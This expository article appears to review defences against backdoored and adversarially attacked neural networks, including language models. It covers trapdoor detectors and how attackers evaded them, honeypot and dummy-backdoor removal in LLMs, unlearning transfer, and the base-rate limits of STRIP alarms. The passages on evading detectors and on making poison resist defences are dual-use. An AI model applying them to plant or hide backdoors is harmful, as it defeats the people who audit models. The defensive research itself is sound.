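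The defence relied on the false assumption that attackers would search only for an input that gets the wrong label. The trapdoor is the easiest result for such a search to find. An attacker whose search also penalises resemblance to the trapdoor can avoid it, because planting one doesn't remove the model's other weaknesses. Gao and colleagues had written in their 2020 review that even an attacker with full access to the model would have "little choice" but to produce trapped examples, but this turned out to be wrong for the baseline version.

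Carlini reports that the defence also failed when the defender kept the signature secret. The detector works only if ordinary adversarial examples resemble the signature, so an attacker can estimate the signature from those examples.

Before these attacks, the defence's inventors had tried a combined search themselves. They reported an AUROC of 0.76 against their strongest attack, with changes 6.3 times larger than the normal limit. Carlini started from the same formulation and reduced the AUROC to 0.46, but could not explain why their attempt had failed.

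Shan and colleagues worked with him on the final version of their paper and made two changes. The detector now compares only a random subset of neurons, which the owner can change at any time, and each label can have several trapdoors. They tested the changes only on MNIST. When the attacker knew the signature, nearly 90% of attacks evaded the baseline detector. Using a random 5% of the neurons cut this to about 40%, and extra trapdoors made little difference. When the owner combined both changes, an attacker who had to estimate the signature succeeded in just under 40% of attempts.

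Each of these figures comes from 50 attacks, ten on each of five models. With so few attacks, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate between about 28% and 54%. The real uncertainty is larger because attacks on the same model aren't fully independent. Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that both attacks "effectively break" the defence in its basic form.

Carlini did not analyse the amended version, but he and four co-authors returned to the defence the next year in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021). They attacked CIFAR-10 models that the defence's inventors had trained. They mention the random choice of neurons but don't make clear whether each label had several trapdoors. At an FRR of 5%, every attack made the model give the chosen wrong label without setting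 off the detector. The original evaluation had put the attack success rate at 2%. The inventors checked the adversarial examples and confirmed that they evaded detection.

In the same tests, the detector still did well against the single-step FGSM attack, with an AUROC of 0.994. A trapdoor can therefore catch attackers who run standard tools and don't account for it. The evidence so far suggests that it offers little protection against someone who knows about the defence and has the model's weights.

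### Injected attractors

Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, object that the training goals for a trapdoor don't require the model's gradients to point towards it. They support this with a model that meets the goals and still wouldn't catch anyone. It combines three networks: an ordinary classifier C, a network W that works out which trapdoor an image contains, and a network D that gives the probability that it contains one at all. The output is

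M(x) = D(x)·W(x) + (1 − D(x))·C(x)

D is close to 1 on a patterned image, and the model gives the trapdoor's label. D is close to 0 on a clean image, and the model behaves like the ordinary classifier. An attack that starts from a clean image should therefore follow C's gradients and find the same adversarial examples as it would in an unprotected model.

Even a small D could rise steeply near the image and steer the search, so Zhang and colleagues measured the gradients on 10,000 MNIST images and found that C's contribution dominated. The model is artificial, and the trapdoored models that Shan and colleagues trained did lead standard attacks to the trapdoor. But an owner can't infer this from high clean accuracy and a pattern that works, and has to run attacks to check.

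Their alternative puts the condition on the gradients directly. An attractor is a point x₀ such that, throughout a region around it,

cos(∇L(x), x₀ − x) ≥ 1 − μ

where L is the function that guides the attacker's search and μ is small. In words, the gradient points almost straight at x₀. To scatter many such points over the space of possible images, Zhang and colleagues add the output of a watermark decoder, a network that measures how strongly an image matches each of several hidden messages, to the output of the classifier. They tie one message to each class. The decoder's output is small compared with the classifier's, so predictions on clean images rarely change, but its gradients are much larger and dominate the attacker's search. When the attacker raises the score for a class, the match with that class's message rises as well, and the detector looks for unusual matches.

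Clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 90.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues ran 18 attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. At an FRR of 5%, the most successful attack fooled the CIFAR-10 model undetected in 18.1% of attempts, and 13 of the 18 succeeded in less than 3%.

An attacker who has the weights can separate the decoder from the classifier. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues merge the two into a single network, though they suspect that someone could get round this. The merged version was weaker. When the researchers smoothed the gradients during the search, 46.2% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded undetected at an FRR of 0.5%.

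Attackers can also build adversarial examples on a separate model trained on similar data and use them against the protected one. When any wrong label counted as a success, FGSM examples made this way fooled the merged CIFAR-10 model 73.3% of the time and an unprotected one 76.1% of the time, so the attractors barely helped.

When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, such transfers worked only 2.9% to 14.3% of the time even on the unprotected model. Shan and colleagues used only attacks of this kind to test the claim that planting a trapdoor stops adversarial examples from carrying over from a clean copy, and these attacks seem to transfer poorly anyway. The success rates they reported were lower, at 3% or less, but the two groups used different models and data, so it is hard to say how much the trapdoor contributed.

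### Trapdoors in text models

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) applies the idea to text classifiers. The owner picks a few trapdoor words for each label, such as "queen gambit" for positive reviews, and trains the classifier to associate them with that label. A second, smaller classifier takes the output of the model's last layer as input and estimates whether a text contains an attack. The defence is meant to catch what the paper calls a universal trigger, a phrase that makes the model misclassify most texts. An attacker finds this phrase by searching a finished model, much as with a universal adversarial patch for images, and doesn't need a backdoor.

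*Snare* (2026) applies a similar defence to language models. Some attackers get round a model's refusals by using an optimiser to find text that they append to a forbidden request. The defence, TrapSuffix, trains traps into the model so that the search either stalls at harmless strings or produces strings with a recognisable fingerprint. Here too, the defence has an effect only if the attacker runs a search.

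### Why a trapdoor need not catch another party's trigger

Someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger, so they can add it to an input and submit it without following gradients or sending trial queries. A trapdoor therefore has no search to divert.

The detector would flag that input only if its activations happened to resemble the owner's signature. In the three-neuron example, a hostile trigger might produce activations of (0, 1, 9). The score for the label is again 10, so the model gives the label the attacker wants, but the similarity to the signature is 0.01, lower than for the clean image. A trigger with the same target label as the trapdoor has to produce a high score for that label, but images that really belong to the class also score high, and the owner has set the threshold to let nearly all of them pass.

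The owner can't record a signature for the hostile trigger either, because that requires images containing the trigger. Adding more trapdoors doesn't provide this signature, since each one only yields the signature of a pattern the owner already knows.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a trapdoor detector flags inputs that carry another party's trigger. Shan and colleagues, Carlini, and Bryniarski and colleagues all tested it only on adversarial examples. A researcher could easily run such a test by poisoning part of the training data with a second trigger, planting the trapdoors as usual, and measuring the share of triggered images that the detector flags. If it flagged about 5% of them at an FRR of 5%, it would be doing no better than chance. The result might well differ between triggers, since a noisy square similar to the owner's pattern would be more likely to activate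 the same neurons than a slight warping of the image.

Trapdoors can also interfere with other checks. Shan and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, a method that searches a model for labels that are unusually easy to reach from any input, on models with a trapdoor for every label. It found none of them, because it looks for outliers and every label had a shortcut. A hostile backdoor in the same model would probably not stand out either. An owner who wants to scan a model of uncertain origin with this kind of method should therefore do so before planting trapdoors.

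## Planting a known backdoor to suppress an unknown one

A trapdoor isn't designed to stop an attacker who already knows a working trigger. Several research groups have tried to stop such an attacker by planting a second backdoor whose trigger the defender knows. In some methods, the planted backdoor stays in the model and overrides the attacker's whenever the defender activates it. In others, the defender plants a backdoor and then trains it away, hoping that the attacker's backdoor will disappear with it.

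### Overriding the attacker's trigger on every input

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, introduced a method called PDB for users who train a model on data that someone may have poisoned. These users have what Wei and colleagues call a "home field" advantage, because they control the training. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, describe PDB's two main ingredients as a trigger that attackers can't access and a reversible mapping of labels. For a digit classifier, the procedure could look like this:

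1. Pick a secret pattern and a rule that changes every label, such as adding one, so that 3 becomes 4 and 9 becomes 0.
2. Add images to the training data that carry the pattern and have the changed labels. The model learns to call a 3 with the pattern a 4.
3. Once the model is in use, stamp the pattern on every incoming image and subtract one from the model's answer.

When the input is a clean image of a 3, the defender therefore adds the pattern, the model outputs a 4, and the defender converts the label back to 3 for the user. If the image also carries the attacker's trigger, the defensive backdoor is supposed to override the attacker's. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) counts PDB among the defences that get better results by assuming a stronger defender.

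The protection depends on the third step. PDB suppresses the attacker's trigger only while the defensive trigger is active, so the attacker's backdoor may still work in a copy of the model that runs without the defensive trigger. Everyone who deploys the model needs both the defensive trigger and the rule.

As with repaired images, a low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't guarantee correct labels. Suppose the attacker's trigger overrides the defender's, and the model labels every triggered digit as 7. The user subtracts one and gets 6. The ASR is zero because no triggered digit is read as a 7, but nearly all of them have the wrong label.

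### Drawing the backdoor into a part the defender discards

In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) attach a small extra classifier, called a honeypot, to a language model during fine-tuning. The honeypot is meant to absorb the backdoor, and the defender removes the honeypot when training ends. Inputs to the finished model need no special treatment.

A language model's lower layers mostly represent words, phrases and sentence structure, and the meaning of the whole text emerges in the higher layers. When Tang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of different layers, the lower layers were enough to recognise poisoned examples but not to judge whether a film review was positive. They therefore connect the honeypot to the first layer. The honeypot trains alone for one pass through the data, and then the main classifier starts training alongside it.

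The honeypot's loss function favours examples it already finds easy:

L = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the honeypot assigns to the example's label, and q is 0.5. Compared with the usual loss, this loss multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q. An example with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with p = 0.1 gets 0.32, so the honeypot's training is concentrated on the poisoned examples that it learned quickly.

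For each example, the defender then calculates

W = (honeypot's loss on the example) / (main classifier's average loss over the last 100 steps)

and leaves the example out of the main classifier's training if W is below 0.1. If the main classifier's average loss is 0.6, a poisoned example with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has a W of 0.03 and drops out. A clean example with a honeypot loss of 0.5 has a W of 0.83 and stays in.

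Tang and colleagues tested the honeypot defence on short film reviews with 5% of the training data poisoned. Without a defence, all four kinds of trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. With the honeypot, the ASR was 6.6% for a meaningless word, 7.7% for an inserted sentence, 20.9% for a biblical writing style and 22.9% for a particular sentence structure. Average accuracy on clean reviews fell from 94.4% to 93.2%.

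The 6.6% may be as low as the ASR can go. The model trained against the word trigger also misclassified 6.3% of clean reviews, and because there are only two classes, any misclassified review from outside the attacker's class gets the attacker's label. A model with no backdoor would probably have about the same ASR. Style and structure triggers change the whole sentence, which could cause extra mistakes, so the 20.9% and 22.9% may overstate how much of the backdoor is left.

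The cut-off for W shows how little a user learns from clean accuracy. These are the results for the word trigger at different cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.57% | 34.57% |
| 0.1 | 93.71% | 6.52% |
| 0.2 | 93.32% | 6.34% |
| 0.4 | 83.54% | 13.42% |
| 0.8 | 67.10% | 30.28% |

A user would notice that a cut-off of 0.4 is too high because accuracy drops by ten points. A cut-off of 0.05 gives almost the same accuracy as 0.1 but leaves the backdoor five times as effective, and only someone with the trigger can see that difference. The gap was wider on longer film reviews, where the ASR was 46.3% at 0.05 and 5.6% at 0.1.

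Attackers can also make the poison harder to learn. Tang and colleagues lowered the number of poisoned examples, gave half of them correct labels, and used only parts of the trigger during training. The combination raised the ASR to 24.9%, compared with 7.7% for an ordinary sentence trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a similar defence, in which a shortcut branch of the network is meant to learn the poison early in training. The defence reduced the ASR to zero against three standard attacks. But when an attacker trained against the assumption that the shortcut would learn the poison early, the ASR was 99.8% in the main branch and only 55.6% in the shortcut.

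Leaving out an example doesn't show that it was poisoned. Some clean reviews are easy to classify from a single word such as "awful", and the honeypot may learn those quickly too. Tang and colleagues intend the method for any fine-tuning data, whether or not it is poisoned.

### Planting two triggers and training them away

PDB and honeypots require the defender to control the training that would create the backdoor. Locphylax, which Lin and colleagues propose in *Backdoor Collapse*, is for a defender who has downloaded a finished language model, can change its weights, and has some clean data.

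1. Choose two triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and a neutral response, such as "What can I say".
2. Fine-tune the model on clean examples with normal answers and on triggered examples with the neutral response.
3. During the same training, pull the model's internal representations of the two triggers together.
4. Fine-tune again on clean examples and on examples with the planted triggers, all with correct answers.

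The third step uses a clustering loss. Let h be the list of activations in the last layer for one triggered example, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the averages of these lists for each of the two triggers. Each triggered example contributes

|h − μ₁|² + |h − μ₂|²

and the defender averages this over the examples for each trigger and adds the two averages. The loss is small only when both groups of examples are close together. The total loss in training is

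L = L_planting + α L_cluster

where α is a power of ten that brings the two losses to a similar size. If the planting loss starts at 3.2 and the clustering loss at 450, α is 0.01.

Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger also joined this cluster, although the defender had never used it in training. In their example, the attacker's trigger, "Current year 2024", made the model begin its answers with "Aha". After the defender planted its own triggers, the attacker's trigger produced "What can I say" instead. They conclude that the planted behaviour overwrites the attacker's, and that then teaching the model to answer the planted triggers normally makes it answer the attacker's trigger normally too.

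To look for a mechanism, the researchers disabled the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, one at a time. In a model whose backdoor came from manipulated human feedback, disabling a head in layer 5 cut the ASR by 97% on average before they planted the known backdoor, but by only 22% afterwards. In layer 7, the reduction rose from 19% to 96%. The model had apparently started processing the attacker's trigger in a different layer. This shift is better evidence of a mechanism than the cluster in the last layer, which could form simply because all the triggers now lead to the same answer.

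In the main test, the model classified film reviews, and the attacker's trigger was a word, a phrase or a passage of several lines. The table gives the average ASR over the three triggers, in per cent. Fine-Mixing combines the suspect model's weights with those of a clean version from before fine-tuning.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | PDB | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
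| Mistral-7B | 95.6 | 41.5 | 39.9 | 18.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.3 | 18.1 | 27.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3 | 89.6 | 39.0 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

(The three results for Llama without a defence actually average 94.3%.) Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 94.4% and 95.4% with Locphylax.

Fine-tuning on clean data alone removed some backdoors. On Mistral, it reduced the ASR of the word trigger from 90.2% to 1.6%, so Locphylax's 0.64% is little evidence that the planted triggers helped. The phrase trigger on Llama is a much better test, because it still worked every time after fine-tuning on clean data but never after Locphylax.

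PDB's results also vary widely around their averages. On Mistral, it left an ASR of 3.6% for the word trigger but 100% for the long passage. Wei and colleagues designed PDB for use during the original training, with a stamp on every input and a mapping of labels. Lin and colleagues applied it to models that already had a backdoor and don't explain how they adapted those steps, so the comparison may be unfair to PDB.

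Locphylax did less well when the trigger was a sentence structure. In a test with harmful requests that the model should refuse, nearly one attack in four still succeeded on Llama (an ASR of 23.07%), although Lin and colleagues call this excellent robustness. In another test, the backdoored model began with a refusal before giving the harmful answer. Locphylax brought the ASR to zero on both models tested, but with only 26 examples, so the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

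ASR can also fall before the model behaves normally. Lin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model gives the attacker's response. After the planting stage, a trigger that produces "What can I say" instead of "Aha" no longer counts as a success, though it still controls the output. The final retraining is supposed to restore the correct answer, and it does so in the examples they print.

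### Planting a backdoor with the attacker's aim

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* is by researchers at Tohoku University and the Japanese telecoms company NTT. Their method plants a single trigger and uses no clustering loss, but the defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do. In the main experiments, the attacker wants it to comply with harmful requests.

The researchers started by measuring how different triggers change a model's internal activations. For each layer, they take the activations for a prompt with the trigger, subtract those for the same prompt without it, and average the differences over 50 prompts:

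TAC(t) = average of [h(prompt with trigger t) − h(prompt)]

They then compare the averages for two triggers by cosine similarity, the measure that trapdoor detectors use.

The researchers compared three types of trigger: inserted words, writing styles and sentence structures. From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same type had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types usually had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. This may partly be because both triggers lead to similar harmful answers. The similarity was still high on prompts where the two triggers produced clearly different answers, but the researchers found only four such prompts out of 99. They also compared the triggers with an optimised string that gets round a model's refusals without a backdoor. On 16 prompts with closely matching answers, the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled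 the optimised string.

The defence for a finished model takes two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. Plant the dummy backdoor with 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. Include 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become harmful in general.
2. Remove it with 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", each paired with a refusal.

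Both rounds together took less than nine minutes on a single graphics card for each model of seven or eight billion parameters. A user who trains on outside data can instead add the dummy examples during the original fine-tuning and then run the removal round.

The table shows the ASR of the unknown backdoor before and after treatment of finished models, in whole per cent.

| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
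|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84 → 1 | 85 → 1 | 78 → 0 |
| Shakespearean style | 93 → 7 | 88 → 3 | 87 → 1 |
| Sentence structure | 78 → 2 | 75 → 1 | 55 → 0 |

Each result comes from one run with 99 test requests, so one request changes the ASR by about a percentage point, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The method also worked on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and on models with three unknown backdoors at once. General usefulness, which another language model scored from 0 to 10, rose slightly on Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 on Mistral.

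Ordinary training on refusals was less effective. On Llama it left the ASR at 58% for the random string, 88% for the Shakespearean style and 24% for the sentence structure. But the dummy method also trains the model on refusals of requests that contain a strange word, which the ordinary training didn't include. Researchers could test how much the planting contributes by skipping it and running only the removal round.

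A high ASR before treatment doesn't always mean that a backdoor is active. In another experiment, the researchers used a biblical style as the dummy trigger. Before they planted it, models with other backdoors already complied with 72% to 86% of harmful requests in that style. An existing backdoor may respond to unfamiliar writing in general, or the rewriting may make a request hard to recognise as harmful. The ASR counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing the same requests on a model with no backdoor would show how much of the compliance comes from the style alone.

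A serious limitation is that the defender must know the attacker's aim. The researchers took models whose unknown backdoor made them comply with harmful requests, and planted a dummy backdoor that made them begin their answers with an insult. Removing the dummy reduced the unknown backdoor's ASR only from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and left it at about 83% on Mistral. When both backdoors were meant to produce the insult, the ASR after removal was at most 3%.

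The researchers suggest that defenders who don't know the attacker's aim could plant several dummy backdoors, but they didn't test this. They point out that an attacker could have practically unlimited aims for a text generator. They also didn't test the defence against attackers who design a backdoor to change the model's activations differently from the dummy.

Locphylax is supposed to work without the defender knowing the attack's aim, since its planted triggers lead to a neutral phrase. It reduced the effect of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. However, Lin and colleagues seem to have taken their clean data from the same task as each attack, so the final training would have taught the model to respond correctly to the affected requests. A defender who picks data from the right task already knows something about the attack's aim. A fair comparison would run both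 methods with data unrelated to the attack.

### Which removals carry over to other backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, from the French research institute Inria and the technology company Thales, studied how removing one backdoor affects others that the defender hasn't targeted. They used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, each with eight backdoors in four pairs:

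- continue the text in French, or in German
- describe something positive, or something negative
- write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- write in capitals, or in lower case

Each backdoor had a trigger of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues planted all eight in the Qwen and Llama models by continuing pretraining. The Gaperon models already contained the two language backdoors from their original pretraining, so the researchers only had to add the other six.

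To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text and inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the passages without changing what followed. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. The training took 20 batches of 1,024 passages, so the model saw the trigger about 200 times. As a control, they also trained on text without triggers.

On the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. The control, extra training on clean text, had no effect on any of the backdoors, so it doesn't explain the transfer. Such a control is necessary for each model and trigger, because Lin and colleagues found that clean data did remove a word trigger from Mistral.

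The fixed sentences were the exception in every model. On the larger Llama model, the two fixed-sentence backdoors kept an average ASR of nearly 100% after other kinds of backdoor were removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence depends on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as switching language. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor would then change parts of the model that other backdoors also use, while removing the others would leave enough of its mechanism intact for it to keep working. They didn't test this explanation directly.

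Fixed outputs aren't always so resistant. The defence worked well against the insult in the NTT experiments, which was also a fixed phrase, but the dummy backdoor there produced the same phrase. "BOB" and "ALICE" produce different sentences, and even between those two the transfer was uneven.

To compare removals, Bouger and colleagues measure how much each one changes every component of the model when the text ends with a given trigger. This produces a list of numbers for each removal. The distance between removals i and j is

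CASD = Σ |dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c)|

where d(c) is the average change in component c. If two removals change three components by (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.3), the distance is 0.2. The measure compares only the size of the changes, so two removals that push a component in opposite directions can look identical.

An untargeted backdoor usually stayed active until the distance to its own removal fell below a certain level, and then its ASR dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 on the Gaperon models. A defender can't use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed it.

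Transfer also occurred between backdoors from different stages of training. On the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added after pretraining, weakened the language backdoors planted during pretraining. A defender who receives a backdoored model must also add the known backdoor after the unknown one. Bouger and colleagues propose planting backdoors and then removing them as a kind of vaccination.

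All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. To test this, the researchers changed the positive backdoor's trigger to ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. These two backdoors had affected each other only weakly before the change, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shared form contributed.

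### What the defender can see

These methods are all forms of blind removal, so the steps are the same for clean and backdoored models. A defender using the dummy method plants "BadMagic", confirms that it works, removes it, and confirms that it no longer works. A clean model should also learn the word and then unlearn it.

The results on Llama show why the defender's measurements don't establish whether a model has a backdoor. The first two rows come from experiments that added the dummy backdoor during fine-tuning. The last row is what one would expect for a clean model.

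| Model before treatment | Dummy trigger's ASR, planted → removed | Unknown trigger's ASR, planted → removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile backdoor with the same aim as the dummy | 78% → 1% | 77% → 1% |
| Hostile backdoor with a different aim | 100% → 1% | 80% → 62% |
| No hostile backdoor | High → near zero | Undefined |

A defender sees only the middle column, where all three cases end the same way. The experimenters could fill in the last column, and measure every other such ASR in these studies, only because they had the "unknown" trigger. Lin and colleagues also needed the attacker's trigger to find out that it had joined the planted cluster.

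The NTT experiments produced one possible sign of an existing backdoor that a defender could have measured. Before the researchers planted "BadMagic", the Llama model with the random-string backdoor already complied with 33% of harmful requests that contained the word, compared with 5% of those without it. But the Llama model with the sentence-structure backdoor complied with only 5% of requests containing "BadMagic" and 3% of those without it, so a low compliance rate doesn't rule out a backdoor. A high rate doesn't prove that a model has one either, unless clean models respond differently to the same word.

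Even when the tester has the trigger, a low ASR after treatment shows only that the trigger rarely produced the attacker's response in that test. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) ask whether such a result justifies claiming that the backdoor is gone, and study attacks that reactivate backdoors after a defence. Researchers found in September 2026 that a procedure similar to plant-and-remove can weaken the detectable signs of a backdoor while the original backdoor survives.

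## What alarms and silence say about the model

Gao and colleagues built STRIP to judge individual inputs, but they also use it to draw a conclusion about the model. In their digit example, the classifier predicted 7 whichever digit they blended into an 8 stamped with the trigger. They write that such constant predictions "can only occur" if the model has a backdoor and the input carries the trigger, and they conclude that the model is "very likely backdoored".

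Their measurements give this some support. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a small patch as the trigger, every triggered image scored almost zero, far below any clean image. Such a score is much more suspicious than one of 0.27, just below the threshold of 0.28. A user who keeps the scores as well as the alarms can use that difference.

But "can only occur" is too strong for an ordinary alarm. The user sets the threshold so that 1% of clean images fall below it, and those images raise alarms whether or not the model has a backdoor. How strongly an alarm indicates a backdoor also depends on how common triggered inputs are, which the STRIP paper doesn't discuss.

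### The chance that a flagged input is triggered

Let r be the share of inputs that carry the trigger, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false rejection rate (FRR). Bayes' rule gives

P(triggered | flagged) = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

Suppose a model definitely has a backdoor and one input in 10,000 carries the trigger. The detector catches 99.5% of triggered inputs at an FRR of 1%, roughly STRIP's average result on images. Then

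0.995 × 0.0001 / (0.995 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0099

If 100 of a million inputs are triggered, the detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 clean ones. A flagged input would therefore have about a 1% chance of being triggered.

The same detector looks very different when triggered inputs are common:

| Share of inputs that are triggered | Chance that a flagged input is triggered |
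|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The main STRIP tests used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, which corresponds to the first row. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) criticises this practice in research on detecting network intrusions, where test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does. In one of its examples, attacks make up 40% of the test data.

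Security researchers have known about the problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson published a paper on it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his medical example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate, the same numbers as in the last row. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a shorter form of the calculation, in which the odds after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by d/f. Here d/f is 99.5, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 100.

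### What one alarm adds to the case against the model

The calculation so far assumed that the model had a backdoor. A user who doesn't know this needs to compare how often an alarm occurs in a backdoored model and in a clean one. In a clean model, the chance that any given input raises an alarm is f. In a backdoored model, it is f(1 − r) + d·r. The ratio of the two is

1 + r(d/f − 1)

With one triggered input in 10,000, the ratio is 1.0099. If the user initially gave the model a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, a single alarm would raise that to 5.05%. Even if half the inputs to a backdoored model were triggered, the alarm would raise it only to 73%. An alarm would therefore make a backdoor "very likely" only if attacks were frequent, the model was already under suspicion, or the score was much more extreme than the threshold.

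### Counting alarms over 10,000 inputs

A user could instead wait and count. The table gives the expected number of alarms among 10,000 inputs with the same detector.

| Model and inputs | Expected alarms |
|---|---|
| Clean model | 100 |
| Backdoored model, no triggered inputs | 100 |
| Backdoored model, 1 triggered input | 101 |
| Backdoored model, 50 triggered inputs | 149 |

The number of alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so one extra alarm can't be distinguished from chance variation. A user who suspects a backdoor whenever the count reaches 124 will wrongly suspect a clean model about once in every 100 counts. An attacker would have to send about 24 triggered inputs to have an even chance of pushing the count that high.

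The first two rows are the same because the user calibrates the threshold on the model under test. Gao and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that need reference models, since each model gets a threshold that suits it. But calibration also fixes in advance the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm. If a backdoor shifts the scores of all clean inputs up or down, the threshold moves with them and the share stays at 1%.

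Using one threshold for every model wouldn't solve this. Two of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models in the STRIP paper had thresholds of 0.28 and 0.38. Applying 0.28 to every model would flag only about 0.4% of clean images on the second, but about 87% of clean digits on the digit classifier with the square trigger. The alarm rate would mostly depend on the data and the network.

Fifty triggered inputs raise the count to 149 alarms, about five standard deviations above normal if the true FRR is exactly 1%. But a threshold based on 2,000 clean inputs sets the FRR only approximately. This uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the count from 10 to about 24, so 149 alarms are only two standard deviations above normal. A larger calibration set would help, but the count can also rise without a backdoor. If a new camera or a change in the weather raised the FRR to 1.5%, a clean model would produce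 about 150 alarms.

A security analyst who investigates 12 alerts an hour, the rate Erbacher uses, would need more than eight hours to check 100 alarms. Erbacher also calculates that a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, with a false-positive rate of 0.37%, would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift to check the false alarms.

### What silence is worth

A detector with an FRR of 1% should raise occasional false alarms, so one that raises no alarms in 10,000 inputs is almost certainly faulty. For example, the calculated threshold for the digit classifier fell below zero, so the detector could not flag anything. In practice, silence from a working detector means that the user has investigated every alarm and found no trigger.

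If no triggered input arrived during that time, and a backdoored model treats clean inputs as a clean model would, the user is equally likely to see any given set of scores from either model. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the scores don't change the probability that the model has a backdoor, however many clean inputs arrive.

Usually the user doesn't know whether any triggered input arrived. Let a be the chance that an attacker would have sent one to a backdoored model during the period, and assume that investigations always identify a trigger correctly. Then

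odds after silence = odds before × (1 − a·d)

Starting again from a 5% chance of a backdoor, with d at 99.5%, the results are:

| Chance that a backdoored model would have received a triggered input | Chance of a backdoor after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

Silence is reassuring only if an attacker would probably have used the backdoor by now and the detector would have caught the trigger. The attacker decides when to use the backdoor, and someone who planted one in a face-recognition system to enter a building on one particular day has no reason to use it earlier. Whether the detector would catch the trigger depends on what the trigger is, which the user doesn't know. If it is source-specific or of another kind that the detector usually misses, d could be close to zero, and silence would again leave the probability of a backdoor almost unchanged.

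### When clean inputs expose the model

A backdoored model doesn't always treat clean inputs as a clean model would. Gao and colleagues found an exception on CIFAR-10 when they tried to train a backdoored model that would evade their own score. They stamped a large trigger pattern on 600 training images and gave them the attacker's label. They blended each of these images with ten random clean ones, gave every blend a random label, and added the blends to the training data. They wanted the model to be unsure about blended images that carried the trigger, as it is about blended clean ones.

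The backdoor worked on 99.95% of triggered images, and the scores of clean and triggered images became similar. Clean accuracy was 86.61%, compared with 87.34% for an ordinary backdoor with the same pattern. But the training also made the model's predictions on blended clean images extremely uncertain. These images always scored more than 3.0 bits, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32. With the ordinary backdoor, clean images had a mean score of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.31, which puts 3.0 about six standard deviations above the mean. A similar abnormality appeared on traffic signs.

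A user could have noticed this from the raw scores during calibration, before the model went into use and without seeing a triggered image. The alarms would not have helped, because the calibrated threshold would have been somewhere above 3.0 and would have flagged 1% of clean images as usual.

This kind of check can catch attackers whose training changes how the model handles blended clean images. It requires knowing roughly what scores are typical for that network and dataset, which probably means training a clean model for comparison, a step STRIP otherwise avoids. Unusual results also need checking for causes other than a backdoor. Strongly regularised models give high scores to clean images too, and the scores of clean digits can't follow a normal distribution closely because they lie so near zero.

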